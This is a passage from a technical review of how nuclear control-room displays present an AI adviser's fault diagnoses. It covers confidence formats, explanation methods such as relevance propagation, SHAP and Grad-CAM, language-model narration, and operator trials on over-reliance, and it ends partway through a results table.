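The table compares ways to show confidence in a diagnosis on the screen. In its example, pressure in the component cooling water system has fallen, and the adviser gives a leak 70%, a pump trip 20% and a stuck valve 10%. The last two columns are based on reasoning about the task, since none of the experiments above compared all these formats.

| Format | What the operator sees | What it supports | How it can mislead |
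|---|---|---|---|
| Word | Leak: likely | Reading the diagnosis aloud to the crew | People attach different chances to the same word |
| Percentage | Leak: 70% | Weighing a check against its cost | It looks precise even when it is not calibrated |
| Interval | Leak: 60–78% | Judging how much evidence lies behind the percentage | Operators may take it for the size of the leak |
| Ranked candidates | Leak 70%, pump trip 20%, stuck valve 10% | Choosing a check that separates the candidates | The list seems to cover every possible cause |
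| Trend | Leak: 40%, 55%, 70% over the last minute | Deciding whether to wait for a clearer answer | A steady rise looks like independent confirmation |
| "Don't know" | No reliable diagnosis | Returning to the symptoms | When it is absent, the plant state seems familiar |

**Words** such as "probably a leak" are easier to pass on aloud than a row of figures, which helps because the supervisor often hears a diagnosis instead of reading it. But one operator may take "likely" to mean 60% and another 90%. The plant can set a single meaning in training, for example by reserving "likely" for diagnoses that have been right in 70% to 90% of comparable tests.

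**Percentages** are easier to compare with the adviser's record, especially when the display gives them as counts. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, cite an experiment on skin cancer screening by Cao and colleagues, in which counts helped people adjust their reliance more appropriately and reduced confirmation bias. Wording such as "right in 7 of 10 similar cases" also usefully prompts readers to ask what the designer counted as similar. The record could be quite different for all leaks, leaks at this power level and all diagnoses with a score near 70%.

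**Intervals** around a percentage are hard to interpret. If the adviser was right in 70 of 100 comparable diagnoses, a standard 95% interval for its true accuracy runs from about 60% to 78%. If it was right in 7 of 10, the interval runs from about 40% to 89%. The difference matters to a designer deciding whether to trust the record, but in both cases the crew's best estimate is about 70% and their next check is the same.

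Intervals make more sense for quantities, such as the size of a leak or the time left before a trip, but even then they can confuse experienced staff. Rollwagen and colleagues tested a prototype that forecast how many nurses a hospital ward would need, with 95% intervals around the forecasts. The nurses and shift planners often misunderstood the intervals, and seeing the intervals made them less confident in their decisions. In a control room, "trip in 8 to 15 minutes" could lead a crew to plan for the middle of the range. "Trip possible in 8 minutes" gives them the figure they need, because acting too early usually does less harm than acting too late.

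**Ranked candidates** are most useful when the display also gives the observation that would distinguish between them. *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher, 2026) proposes a spacecraft system that would do this. It would keep several hypotheses open, record where the evidence for each came from, ask the crew for observations and send a robot to places the crew could not safely reach. The design addresses the shortage of independent evidence, but the paper illustrates it with scenarios, including one based on a false ammonia alarm on the International Space Station, and does not report a trial with crews.

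**Trends** in the network's confidence help the crew decide whether to wait. In the San Onofre tests, a trend would gradually have distinguished the two doubtful diagnoses, because only one of them ever became assured. But successive diagnoses come from the same instruments, so they are not independent. If a pressure gauge drifts slowly downwards, confidence in a leak could climb from 40% to 70% while the loop remains intact.

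**"Don't know"** should come with the reason whenever one of the adviser's checks can supply it. When the adviser doesn't show "don't know", the state may still be unfamiliar. Even SCOPE, which measures distance from the training data, missed nearly all the slow dilutions of the coolant's boron.

### High confidence in an unfamiliar plant state

The experiments by Spain and Bliss and by Zhang and colleagues both used confidence that matched the real chance of being right. Spain and Bliss arranged the images to fit the displayed numbers, and Zhang and colleagues checked that their model's probabilities agreed closely with the outcomes. Their results are therefore not evidence that a plant adviser with uncalibrated confidence would bring the same benefits.

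People may also act on the number alone. In half of Zhang and colleagues' conditions, participants had to decide whether to use the model's prediction without seeing it. They were still more willing to let the model decide when its confidence was high. A crew in a hurry might accept "leak, 95%" without checking that diagnosis against the symptoms, which would be most dangerous when the plant state is unfamiliar and the 95% is meaningless.

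Even a well-calibrated percentage applies only if the case resembles those in the record. Suppose the adviser reports a leak with 95% confidence, but there is a 30% chance that the true fault is one it was never trained on. The chance of a leak is then 0.70 × 0.95, or about 67%. Nobody can estimate the 30% reliably, because it depends on faults the designers did not foresee, so the adviser should not use a guess about it to adjust the displayed number without telling the operator.

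Changing the format does not solve this, because all these formats start from the same score. "Almost certain" is no safer than 95%. A narrow interval reflects only how well the designer knows the network's record on familiar faults, and a ranked list still leaves out the true cause. If the network keeps giving the same wrong answer, the trend will be flat and look reassuring. Only a separate check can reveal that the score no longer applies.

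When such a check fails, the adviser should remove the percentage instead of placing a small warning beside it. The screen could then read "Unlike the training data. Nearest known fault: leak." This gives the crew a possible lead without suggesting how likely it is. The operators D'Souza consulted would have preferred to see no diagnosis in such a case, and they may be right for a crew under severe time pressure. During a slow disturbance, the crew has time to check the lead, so it seems worth keeping.

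For familiar faults, the screen should show where the confidence figure comes from. "Right in 9 of 10 similar simulator tests" is longer than "90%", but it reminds the crew that the figure does not come from their own plant. A plant with three transients a year would take more than 30 years to collect 100 real cases, and in that time it would change its equipment and probably retrain the network several times.

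## Showing why the network reached its diagnosis

A crew can use a confidence figure to decide how thoroughly to check a diagnosis, and the reasons behind the diagnosis to decide where to start. For example, if the adviser reports a leak in the component cooling water system and shows that the network relied mainly on the falling level in the surge tank, the operator can look at the tank's level gauge first and find out whether anything else supports its reading. A trained network doesn't produce reasons by itself, so separate software has to identify which readings mattered.

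### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards through the network. It starts with the raw score of the diagnosed fault and divides that score among the units in the layer below, according to how much each contributed. It then repeats the division, layer by layer, until it reaches the plant readings. The relevance R of unit j is:

R_j = Σ_i [ a_j w_ji ÷ (Σ_k a_k w_ki + ε) ] × R_i

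Here a_j is the output of unit j, w_ji is the weight of its connection to unit i in the next layer up, and R_i is the relevance already assigned to unit i. The fraction in square brackets is unit j's share of the total input to unit i. The small number ε prevents division by zero.

Suppose a tiny network gives a leak a raw score of 3, with 2 points coming through middle unit A and 1 through middle unit B. The falling tank level contributed 0.6 to unit A and the falling loop pressure contributed 0.2, so they get 75% and 25% of its 2 points. The falling pressure contributed 0.9 to unit B and a falling pump current contributed −0.3, for a total of 0.6, so their shares of its 1 point are 150% and −50%.

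| Reading | Through A | Through B | Relevance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling tank level | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Falling loop pressure | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Falling pump current | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The three scores add up to the original 3. The negative score means the falling pump current counted against a leak, which is correct because a falling current suggests a tripped pump.

### SHAP and Grad-CAM

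SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) measures how the network's output changes as readings are added, without examining the network's internal workings. Suppose the network gives a leak a probability of 10% with neither the pressure nor the tank level, 30% with the pressure alone, 60% with the tank level alone and 90% with both. The pressure adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 25. The tank level scores 55 by the same method, and the two scores add up to the full 80-point rise from 10% to 90%.

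Hundreds of readings can be ordered in far too many ways to try them all, so the software tries only a sample of the orders or uses a shortcut. It also has to fill in the "unknown" readings with values from other cases, which can create combinations that no real plant would produce.

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) was made for networks that process images. It calculates how strongly the fault's score would respond to small changes in the outputs of a late filter layer, and uses this to colour the regions of the image that mattered most. The resulting map is coarser than a score for each reading.

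All three methods explain a network after it has been trained. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Application of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Nuclear Power Plant Operations*, warn that such explanations may not fully reflect how a complex model works and can therefore mislead. They recommend comparing several methods with one another and with the known physics of the plant.

Even a perfectly accurate relevance score shows only which readings the network used. Those readings may be a distant effect of the fault or have no physical connection with it. A network learns whatever distinguishes the faults on its list. If low pressure accompanies every fault on the list, it does not help distinguish them and may score near zero, although an operator would consider it the main symptom. Adding another fault to the list and retraining can change the reasons for a diagnosis even when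 the plant behaves as before.

The label on the screen therefore matters, because an operator who sees the word "cause" may go and repair the highlighted component. "Readings the network used" is an accurate label.

### From 391 variables to a plant map

Shin, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Concept of understandable diagnostic cause visualization with explainable AI*, display relevance scores on an operator's screen. They trained a network on 391 variables from 425 simulated runs of a pressurised water reactor, covering normal operation and 15 abnormal events.

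Their network, like the one for the APR-1400, treats the readings as an image, but they arranged the readings by location so that variables from the same component sit side by side. The 391 variables belong to 30 systems or components, and some are repeated to fill the image's 38 by 50 cells. The network's small filters can then pick up patterns within one part of the plant.

A modified form of relevance propagation scores the variables. It counts only positive contributions, both when it calculates each unit's share and when it adds up the total. In the cooling-water example, the falling pressure would get unit B's full point, and the falling pump current would get zero. The software then rescales all the scores to run from 0 to 1.

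The next step removes explanations that don't fit the physics. Shin and colleagues built a multilevel flow model, which represents the plant as a network of sources, stores and transports of mass and energy. For each of the 15 events, they set one element abnormally high or low. For a leak in the letdown line, which carries coolant out of the reactor circuit for cleaning, they set the line's flow to "low". The model traces the consequences from element to element and produces a tree in which each branch is a possible chain of effects.

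The software combines this tree with the relevance scores as follows:

1. Give each component the highest score among its variables.
2. Add up the component scores along each branch of the tree for the diagnosed event.
3. Choose the branch with the highest total.
4. Show the operator the components on that branch, and leave out all others.

Adding up scores favors long branches over short ones, since every extra component can only raise the total. Shin and colleagues do not discuss this.

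The operator sees the name of the event and a map of the plant with red markers, which are larger for more relevant components. Selecting a component brings up live trends of its most relevant variables. The main screen shows neither the relevance scores nor the network's score for the diagnosis.

Shin and colleagues report three cases, all correctly diagnosed. For each case, the table lists the components behind the entry conditions and shows how the flow model's filter changed the network's three most relevant components.

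| Event | Entry conditions | Removed by the filter | Added instead | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam generator tube leak | Charging system, volume control tank, reactor coolant system, pressurizer | Essential service water | Pressurizer | Low-pressure feedwater heater, steam generator |
| Loss of seal water to a reactor coolant pump | Reactor coolant pump | Steam drying and reheating | Volume control tank | Reactor coolant pump, reactor |
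| Loss of condenser vacuum | Exhaust hood of the low-pressure turbine, condensate system | Essential service water | Circulating water | Low-pressure feedwater heater, condensate system |

In each case, the filter removed one of the three components and a less relevant one took its place. The results also show that a network can use very different evidence from an operator. For the tube leak, the entry conditions concern the loss of coolant from the reactor circuit, but the network relied on the steam generator's level and the temperature at a feedwater heater on the turbine side. Shin and colleagues see this as new insight for the operator. It could be, but the operator would first need to know why a tube leak should affect that temperature, which the map does not show.

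They also tested whether the relevance scores identified readings the network depended on. They replaced the most relevant readings with normal values, one at a time, up to ten, and measured how far the network's performance fell. A lower total score means a larger fall. Relevance propagation scored 9.38, compared with 9.60 for Grad-CAM and 9.96 for a simpler method called saliency mapping.

Relevance propagation therefore did best, but the replacements reduced the network's performance only slightly. Assuming that an unaffected network would score 10, this one kept about 94% of its performance on average. The 391 variables evidently contained plenty of other evidence for the diagnosis, so an operator who finds that the highlighted reading is wrong cannot conclude that the diagnosis is wrong too. The test also evaluated the relevance scores, not the filtered map that the operator would see.

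### Explanations limited to the procedure's variables

Another way to avoid puzzling reasons is to restrict which variables the network can use. *Abnormal State Diagnosis and Operator-centered Explanation Using XAI-based Deep Learning* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses a small network for each of twelve abnormal procedures. Each network receives only variables that its procedure mentions, and a final network combines their outputs. Grad-CAM then explains the diagnosis by colouring the variables of the matching small network.

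Koo and colleagues compared this with a single network that received all 41 variables at once. The two designs were almost equally accurate, at 94.4% and 94.2%. In one example, the single network's explanation highlighted two variables that did not appear in the relevant procedure, which cannot happen in the other design.

This approach suits the way crews work, because the operator is about to check the procedure's symptoms anyway and an explanation in the same terms takes little extra effort. It also makes the limits of the explanation clear in advance, whereas Shin and colleagues let the network use everything and then hide part of what it used.

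But the explanation is still incomplete, because the final network makes the diagnosis from the outputs of all twelve small networks, while Grad-CAM explains only one of them. If that one indicated a different fault and the other eleven outweighed it, the coloured variables would not be the reason for the diagnosis. Restricting the variables can also exclude useful evidence that the procedure's writers did not think of. And if the explanation only repeats the entry conditions, checking those conditions directly against their setpoints is more reliable than Grad-CAM and easier to understand.

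Neither group tested its explanations with operators. Shin and colleagues say that a usability evaluation should follow.

### Putting a diagnosis into words

A language model can turn a diagnosis into sentences and answer questions about it. Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024) connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to Argonne's diagnostic tool PRO-AID in *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*.

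PRO-AID finds faults using equations that must hold in a healthy plant, rather than a neural network. For example, the heat lost by one stream in a heat exchanger must equal the heat gained by the other. When the two sides of an equation stop matching, at least one of the sensors or components involved must be faulty. Each fault makes a particular set of equations fail, and the program looks for the fault that matches the failures it finds.

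For the demonstration, staff at a liquid sodium test loop added 10°C to the output of one temperature sensor. About a minute later, five of the equations no longer balanced, and the pattern matched only a fault in that sensor. The language model named the sensor and listed the five equations with the instruments used in each. When asked why it had ruled out other faults, it answered that they would have unbalanced a different set of equations.

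This is a proper explanation, because the language model only had to put into words a chain of logic that PRO-AID had already worked out. An operator can follow the chain and dispute a step. A neural network has no such chain to show, so a fluent paragraph based on relevance scores would still only list what the network used. Lee, Cho and colleagues mention an earlier program that turned SHAP results into text for staff without training in machine learning. The text may make the scores easier to read, but it adds no evidence for the diagnosis.

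Dave and colleagues also had GPT-4 interpret statistics from a healthy sensor. It wrote that the readings were becoming less consistent over time, then concluded that the sensor was operating normally. The conclusion was right, but it doesn't follow from the reason given. The conclusion may have come from the diagnosis the model already had. An operator reading quickly could easily assume that the reason supports the conclusion.

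More recent work gives language models a larger role. *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing, 2026) proposes a set of software agents for the control room of a gas-cooled reactor. A neural network diagnoses the event from 33 plant variables. Other agents then find the matching steps in the procedures, link them to the controls on the operator's screens, simulate the operator's mental workload and estimate the chance of human error.

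Xiao and colleagues consider invented but plausible instructions an unacceptable danger in a nuclear plant. They therefore tie the procedure steps to a fixed map of the interface and require human approval when the estimated risk is too high. But that risk is mainly the chance of operator error. They write that automatic diagnosis eliminates the human errors of manual diagnosis, and the design they describe has no comparable check on the network's errors. A wrong diagnosis would bring up the wrong procedure, with accurate directions to its controls.

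### What a clearer screen can hide

Shin and colleagues drop negative contributions so that operators can focus on the relevant factors without being confused by conflicting information. For a similar reason, they filter out components that don't fit the physical flow. Operators already have a lot to read during a disturbance, and a highlighted system with no apparent connection to the fault could waste their time. For a cooling-water leak, the unfiltered map had red patches in several unrelated parts of the plant, while the filtered map highlighted two systems.

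But a crew given a wrong diagnosis needs the conflicting information. In the cooling-water example, the real fault could be a tripped pump together with a faulty gauge on the surge tank. The pressure and pump current would fall, and the gauge would wrongly show a falling level. Signed scores would show the operator that the pump current counts against a leak, and the operator would probably check the pump. A map with only positive scores would highlight the tank level and pressure but leave out the pump.

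The flow model makes this worse because it starts from the diagnosis and keeps only the components that the diagnosed fault could affect. If the diagnosis is wrong, the filter will tend to remove the evidence that doesn't fit it, so the wrong diagnosis will come with a tidy, physically sensible explanation. Rescaling the scores can also make a weakly supported diagnosis look as well supported as a strong one, because the strongest reason always gets a 1.

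The three cases suggest that the filter might hide signs of a flaw in the network. Essential service water, which carries waste heat away from plant equipment, was among the most relevant systems for both a steam generator tube leak and a loss of condenser vacuum, two faults with little in common. Shin and colleagues filtered it out because operators would not understand it or it could interfere with their reasoning, but the network did use it. The network may have learned a quirk of the simulator that a real plant would not reproduce. If so, the unfiltered scores contained a useful warning. Shin and Lee's error detector, from the same research group, relies on unusual relevance scores to recognise wrong diagnoses.

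There is little experimental evidence on showing both sides. In a pilot study for *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had online workers judge whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, with help from a simple classifier. Fifty workers saw only the classifier's answer and confidence. Another 50 also saw highlights on the words that supported the answer, and a third group of 50 saw the words for both answers highlighted in different colours. Highlighting only the supporting words made people more likely to follow wrong answers, but less so when they saw both sides. The group that saw one side still did slightly better overall, though neither kind of highlighting changed accuracy significantly.

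A designer could keep the filter so that the map stays clean, and add one line underneath for the strongest reading against the diagnosis, such as "Against: pump current falling". A second line could appear when the filter has removed a large share of the total relevance. To set that threshold, the designer would have to compare the share removed in right and wrong diagnoses, which Shin and colleagues have not done. Engineers should still see the unfiltered scores, since they have time to find out why a network uses service water to diagnose a tube leak.

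### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

Many studies have found that people decide better when a computer explains its advice. Bansal and colleagues noticed a flaw in these studies. The computer was usually much more accurate than the people, so people's results improved whenever something made them agree with it more often. In every study they compared for which figures were available, the computer alone would have done better than the person and computer together.

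They therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. In their main study, 1,626 people judged beer reviews, judged book reviews or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. People with the AI's help did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations added no significant benefit over showing only the AI's confidence. Explanations tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, because people accepted more of its advice in both cases.

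Bansal and colleagues also tried an adaptive version, which explained only the AI's chosen answer when its confidence was high and its top two answers when its confidence was low. This did not significantly improve results either. An adviser that showed evidence for two faults only in doubtful cases would work the same way, so designers should not assume it would help.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, explain such disappointing results by arguing that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit of catching an error. If reading the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, many will skip it and accept the answer.

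Across five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, explanations did not change how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers. In harder mazes, where solving the maze alone took much more effort than checking the explanation, people who saw explanations accepted fewer wrong answers. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced over-reliance further, and so did a larger payment for correct answers.

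Diagnosing a transient is hard, so on this account explanations should help a crew, provided they make checking quick. A list of relevance scores may not do that. An operator who sees "Tank level, 0.8" still has to find the gauge, recall the normal value and work out what a leak would do to it. An operator who sees "Tank level 62%, normally 80%, falling" can compare it with the board in seconds. Unlike a wrong route through a maze, which contains a visible mistake, a wrong diagnosis can come with relevance scores that accurately describe what the network used. Operators can catch the error only if the explanation includes something that would look different if the diagnosis were wrong.

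*Visual fault inspection.* An explanation can also lead people to reject advice that is right. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023), participants looked for faulty bars in pictures of chocolate moulds, each with 81 bars. A simulated AI first reported whether the mould contained a fault. In half of the experiment, a red box also marked where the fault was supposed to be. Participants had five seconds to decide. Both the verdicts and the boxes were right 70% of the time.

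Thirty people took part in each of two experiments. In the second, which used only faults that were hard to see, the boxes had large effects in both directions.

| What the AI reported | Errors without boxes | Errors with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| A real fault, with the box in the right place | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| A real fault, with the box in the wrong place | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| A fault in an intact mould | 9.5% | 6.7% |
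| No fault in a faulty mould | 43.1% | 50.9% |

The differences in the last two rows are not statistically significant. Over all trials, the boxes cut the error rate from 24.3% to 12.5%, because correctly placed boxes were far more common than misplaced ones.

When the AI wrongly reported a fault in an intact mould, people rejected the advice faster if a box marked the supposed fault. They looked at the marked bar, saw nothing wrong with it and decided in 3.1 seconds, compared with 4.1 without a box. But they did the same when the mould did have a fault and the AI had marked the wrong place. Eye tracking showed that they spent less time searching the rest of the mould and looked at the real fault in 54% of these trials, compared with 75% without boxes. They overruled the AI's correct verdict in more than half of the trials with a misplaced box.

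This is the best evidence in favour of the flow model's filter. If an operator sees service water highlighted for a tube leak, checks it and finds nothing wrong, they might reject a correct diagnosis. The experiment's result also depends heavily on the mix of cases. Misplaced boxes appeared in only 10% of the trials, and nobody knows how often a plant adviser would highlight the wrong component. The participants also had much less time than a control room crew, and no colleagues to question their decision.

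*Air traffic control.* Fewer experiments have involved professionals. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (2025), Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues tested 11 experienced controllers, most of them instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. A search program, not a neural network, proposed changes of course for aircraft on conflicting paths. One display showed only the proposed change, and the other added a heat map of the alternatives the program had explored, with safe areas in green and dangerous ones in red.

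Brain recordings indicated a slightly lower workload with the heat map, and the controllers were more willing to use the system. But they did not think the heat map improved their work more than the plain display did. In interviews, the experts preferred the plain display and worried that the heat map would clutter the screen and hide critical information. Participants thought detailed explanations suited training and planning better than live traffic.

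Cartocci and colleagues did not measure whether the heat map helped controllers reject poor solutions, so their results concern comfort and acceptance. The heat map also gave more information than relevance scores do, because a controller could see whether a left turn would have been safe instead of the proposed right turn. The equivalent in a plant would show the readings expected under the second most likely fault.

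*The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) used a task closer to fault diagnosis. Twenty-eight clinicians classified breast images as healthy, benign or malignant. They judged ten images without help, then ten with a neural network's answer. The network was 81% accurate in testing. Later sets added the probability of each class, then the location of the suspected tumour, and finally areas of high and low confidence within that location.

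More explanation did not always increase trust or improve diagnosis. However, everyone went through the conditions in the same order, so practice and fatigue could have hidden an effect of the explanations or been mistaken for one. Rezaeian and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ahn and colleagues in which feedback on outcomes affected trust and performance more than an interpretable model did.

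The Daphne experiment is more encouraging, because numbers and justifications helped most with uncertain diagnoses. But it changed both together, so their effects can't be separated. None of these experiments tested relevance scores with operators diagnosing a plant.

### Having the operator judge first

A designer can make operators think before they see the network's diagnosis, instead of explaining the diagnosis better. Operators might have to enter their own diagnosis first, or wait briefly. Psychologists call these methods cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that they reduced over-reliance significantly more than explanations alone did.

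They also had drawbacks. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the same experiment found that people accepted less of the AI's correct advice too, and that they performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least. The benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. A plant that chose its display based on operators' preferences might therefore reject the most effective design.

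In a control room, the larger drawback of having the crew diagnose first is the delay. If the network can identify a fault in 30 seconds and the crew needs three minutes, waiting for the crew loses two and a half minutes, and saving that time is most of the reason for having the network. In a slow disturbance, the crew has time to go first, which provides a second opinion that the network has not influenced. In a fast one, the network should show its diagnosis immediately.

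Part of the delay would occur anyway, because a network often needs time to settle. One of the San Onofre transients took 62 seconds to diagnose. During that time, the operator at the board could name a suspected system, and the adviser could show its answer when it was ready, even if the operator had not finished.

A crew could also divide the work. The operators would use the network's diagnosis straight away, while the shift technical advisor, who already checks the crew's interpretation independently, would make that check without seeing the diagnosis. The crew would lose no time, and the advisor could still notice that the pump current had fallen. This works only if the advisor is in the room early enough and has not heard the supervisor read the diagnosis aloud.

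## Testing the display with operators

Showing evidence against a diagnosis, or hiding the diagnosis from one crew member, might help the crew catch the network's mistakes. The only way to find out is to watch crews use the display, including when the network is wrong.

### What to measure

The most important measure is how often crews accept a diagnosis, counted separately for right and wrong diagnoses. A crew can be counted as accepting a diagnosis when it opens and follows the procedure for that fault. The table gives invented results for two displays, each tested with 100 diagnoses.

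| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses accepted, of 80 | 76 (95%) | 68 (85%) |
| Wrong diagnoses accepted, of 20 | 14 (70%) | 4 (20%) |
| All diagnoses accepted, of 100 | 90 | 72 |

An experimenter who counted only total acceptance would choose display A, although its users accepted most of the wrong diagnoses. The better display for a plant depends on how often the network is wrong there. If 20 of every 1,000 diagnoses are wrong, crews with display A would reject 49 right ones and accept 14 wrong ones. With display B they would reject 147 right ones and accept 4 wrong ones. Display B avoids 10 wrong acceptances but adds 98 unnecessary rejections, so it is better if accepting a wrong diagnosis does at least about ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That seems plausible in a control room, because a crew that rejects a right diagnosis loses time but can still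 find the fault itself.

A crew that agrees with the network may have reached the same conclusion without it, so the trial also needs crews with no adviser. If 15% of crews without the adviser make a particular mistake, and 35% of crews with it make that mistake when the network does, the adviser accounts for about 20 of those 35 percentage points. Asking each crew for its own diagnosis before it sees the network's would separate agreement from reliance more directly, but the question would make the crew think harder than usual.

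*Time to diagnosis* should run from the start of the fault to the correct diagnosis. An average that leaves out crews who never found the fault makes diagnosis with the display look faster than it is. After a wrong diagnosis, the useful figure is how long the crew takes to abandon it.

*Awareness of the plant's state* is easiest to check by asking operators questions during the exercise, such as whether the surge tank is filling or draining. Operators' ratings of their own awareness afterwards are less reliable, because they don't know what they missed.

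*Workload* ratings usually come from the NASA Task Load Index, which covers mental, physical and time demands, performance, effort and frustration. These ratings can miss real differences. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) reports two NRC simulator studies of emergency procedures, comparing automation that waited for the operator's consent with automation that went ahead unless the operator objected. The second kind did not consistently reduce workload, and in some scenarios people felt more time pressure with it. Brain and heart recordings picked up some effects that the ratings did not.

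*Trust questionnaires* are easy to run and can help to explain the other results, but they can't replace counts of which diagnoses people accept. In the NRC studies, trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two levels of automation, but how much people generally trusted automation, measured before they started, did predict how they used it. Experimenters should therefore measure this general trust beforehand, because if one group happens to contain more trusting people, its display could look better or worse than it is.

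### Why some of the advice must be wrong

If every diagnosis in a trial is right, a crew that accepts anything will be just as accurate as a crew that checks carefully, and faster. Displays that discourage checking will therefore score better in such a trial. Because Sarter and Schroeder included some wrong advice in their study, they were able to find that it left pilots worse off than no advice.

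The wrong diagnoses in the test should be ones the network actually makes, shown with the confidence it reports, because operators can reject an absurd diagnosis too easily. A good set would include a fault missing from the training data, a failed sensor and two faults that look alike, because a display may help operators with one of these and not the others.

The adviser's error rate is harder to choose. If half its diagnoses are wrong, crews will soon distrust it and check everything, which they would not do in a plant where it is nearly always right. At a realistic rate, however, a crew might need hundreds of exercises to see one error. One compromise is to give each crew a long series of correct diagnoses and then a single wrong one. Twenty half-hour exercises would take ten hours, which is feasible over two or three days. The experimenters should tell crews that the adviser can be wrong,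 but not when, and ask them not to discuss the exercises with crews who have yet to take part.

### Three licensed crews at Idaho

Licensed operators tried a system that advised them on faults in the full-scale simulator at Idaho National Laboratory in 2016 and 2017. *Operator-in-the-Loop Study for a Computerized Operator Support System (COSS)* (Ulrich, Lew and colleagues, 2017) describes sessions with three crews of three operators, all from the same American plant. The diagnoses came from PRO-AID, Argonne's equation-based program, not from a neural network.

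The first two crews dealt with a loss of flow in the letdown (coolant-cleaning) line. A failed temperature controller reduced the cooling in this line, and valves closed as the coolant heated up. Each crew faced the problem with the plant's existing analogue board, with a partly digital board, and with a digital board that included the adviser. PRO-AID was not yet connected to this simulator, so the researchers had run it beforehand on recorded data and built the results into the display.

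After each run, an independent consultant led a discussion. The operators wanted early help with diagnosis, and they wanted to see how PRO-AID worked so that they could check its conclusions. They liked having live plant readings inside the steps of a computerised procedure. But when they used that procedure at the control boards, they noticed that they tended to concentrate on it and neglect everything else. They suggested that the supervisor follow their progress from a separate desk and watch the rest of the plant.

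Ulrich and colleagues considered the sample too small for statistics and relied on the operators' comments. A comparison of the three boards would have been hard to interpret anyway, because each crew met essentially the same fault three times and knew roughly what to expect in the later runs, and because the controller failed in a slightly different way when the adviser was present. *Nuclear reactor crew evaluation of a computerized operator support system HMI* (2017) covers the same two crews, so it does not add independent evidence.

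PRO-AID ran live for the third crew, in 2017. It detected a small leak in the letdown line 18 seconds after it began, whereas the plant's alarms would have taken 26 minutes. It could not distinguish the leak from a blockage, and could only place the fault between a valve and a set of filters. In another exercise it detected a leaking pump seal within seconds. The leak was too small to set off an alarm, but the crew confirmed it from the pump pressures within two minutes.

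These times are impressive, but the trial does not show how much time the adviser saved, because no crew tried to find the leak without it. The comparison of 18 seconds with 26 minutes is between the software and the alarms, and an attentive crew might have noticed the reduced letdown flow well before any alarm.

The same crew tried a simpler turbine display that marked a faulty component with a letter and described the problem in a short message. The researchers had chosen its few faults in advance, so it had no general diagnostic model. The operators preferred a graph of the discrepancy to text alone. They also wanted part of the screen permanently reserved for the adviser, so that they could see it was working even when it had found nothing. They thought a list of earlier faults would help them judge whether a new one was genuine.

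The operators worried that if a diagnosis was wrong, highlighting components could draw their attention to the wrong information. They also pointed out that in the letdown leak, the reading they most needed was the reduced flow. Ulrich and colleagues answer that an operator can dismiss the turbine display's message, and that the marked component appears among related readings that could expose a mistake. Both safeguards work only if the operator suspects a mistake, and the sessions included no deliberately wrong diagnosis to test whether operators would. When the turbine display diagnosed a failed sensor, it replaced the reading with an estimate and showed a message saying so. If the sensor was right, this would have removed the best evidence of the mistake, which could make operators less likely to suspect one.

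Ulrich and colleagues conclude that the adviser helps operators by directing their attention to the fault. Their evidence is mostly favourable comments from nine operators at one plant, who had little experience of modern digital controls. The comments are useful for improving the design, but they do not measure how much operators rely on the adviser.

### Ninety-two people and a formaldehyde plant

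*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment, with 92 volunteers in four groups of 23. It used a simulated chemical plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. The first group had plain white alarms and paper procedures. The second had alarms coloured by priority, the third also had its procedures on a screen, and the fourth had both of these and an AI adviser.

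The adviser combined two models, which *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail. An influence diagram, a probability model built from expert knowledge and physical equations, identified the fault. When the remedy required someone to set a control by hand, a neural network suggested the exact value, but it played no part in the diagnosis. If the suggested value fell outside the influence diagram's range, the screen showed only the range. The adviser also listed the steps to take, so the experiment tested a command display as much as a diagnosis.

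Each participant handled three faults. In the first, the automatic pressure control of the methanol tank failed. In the second, the tank's nitrogen supply failed and the participant had to switch to a backup. In the third, the reactor began to overheat amid a flood of alarms, and the participant had to keep it running safely for 18 minutes while a field operator made repairs.

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) analysed 87 of the participants. The table compares the 21 people who had the AI adviser with the 21 who had everything except the adviser.

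| Measure | Pressure control failure | Nitrogen supply failure | Overheating with alarm flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first control action | Shorter | Shorter | No significant difference |
| Time to recover the pressure | Shorter | Shorter | Does not apply |
| Accuracy of the control setting | No significant difference | Better | No significant difference |
| Number of alarms | Fewer | Fewer | No significant difference |
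| Share of people who failed | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

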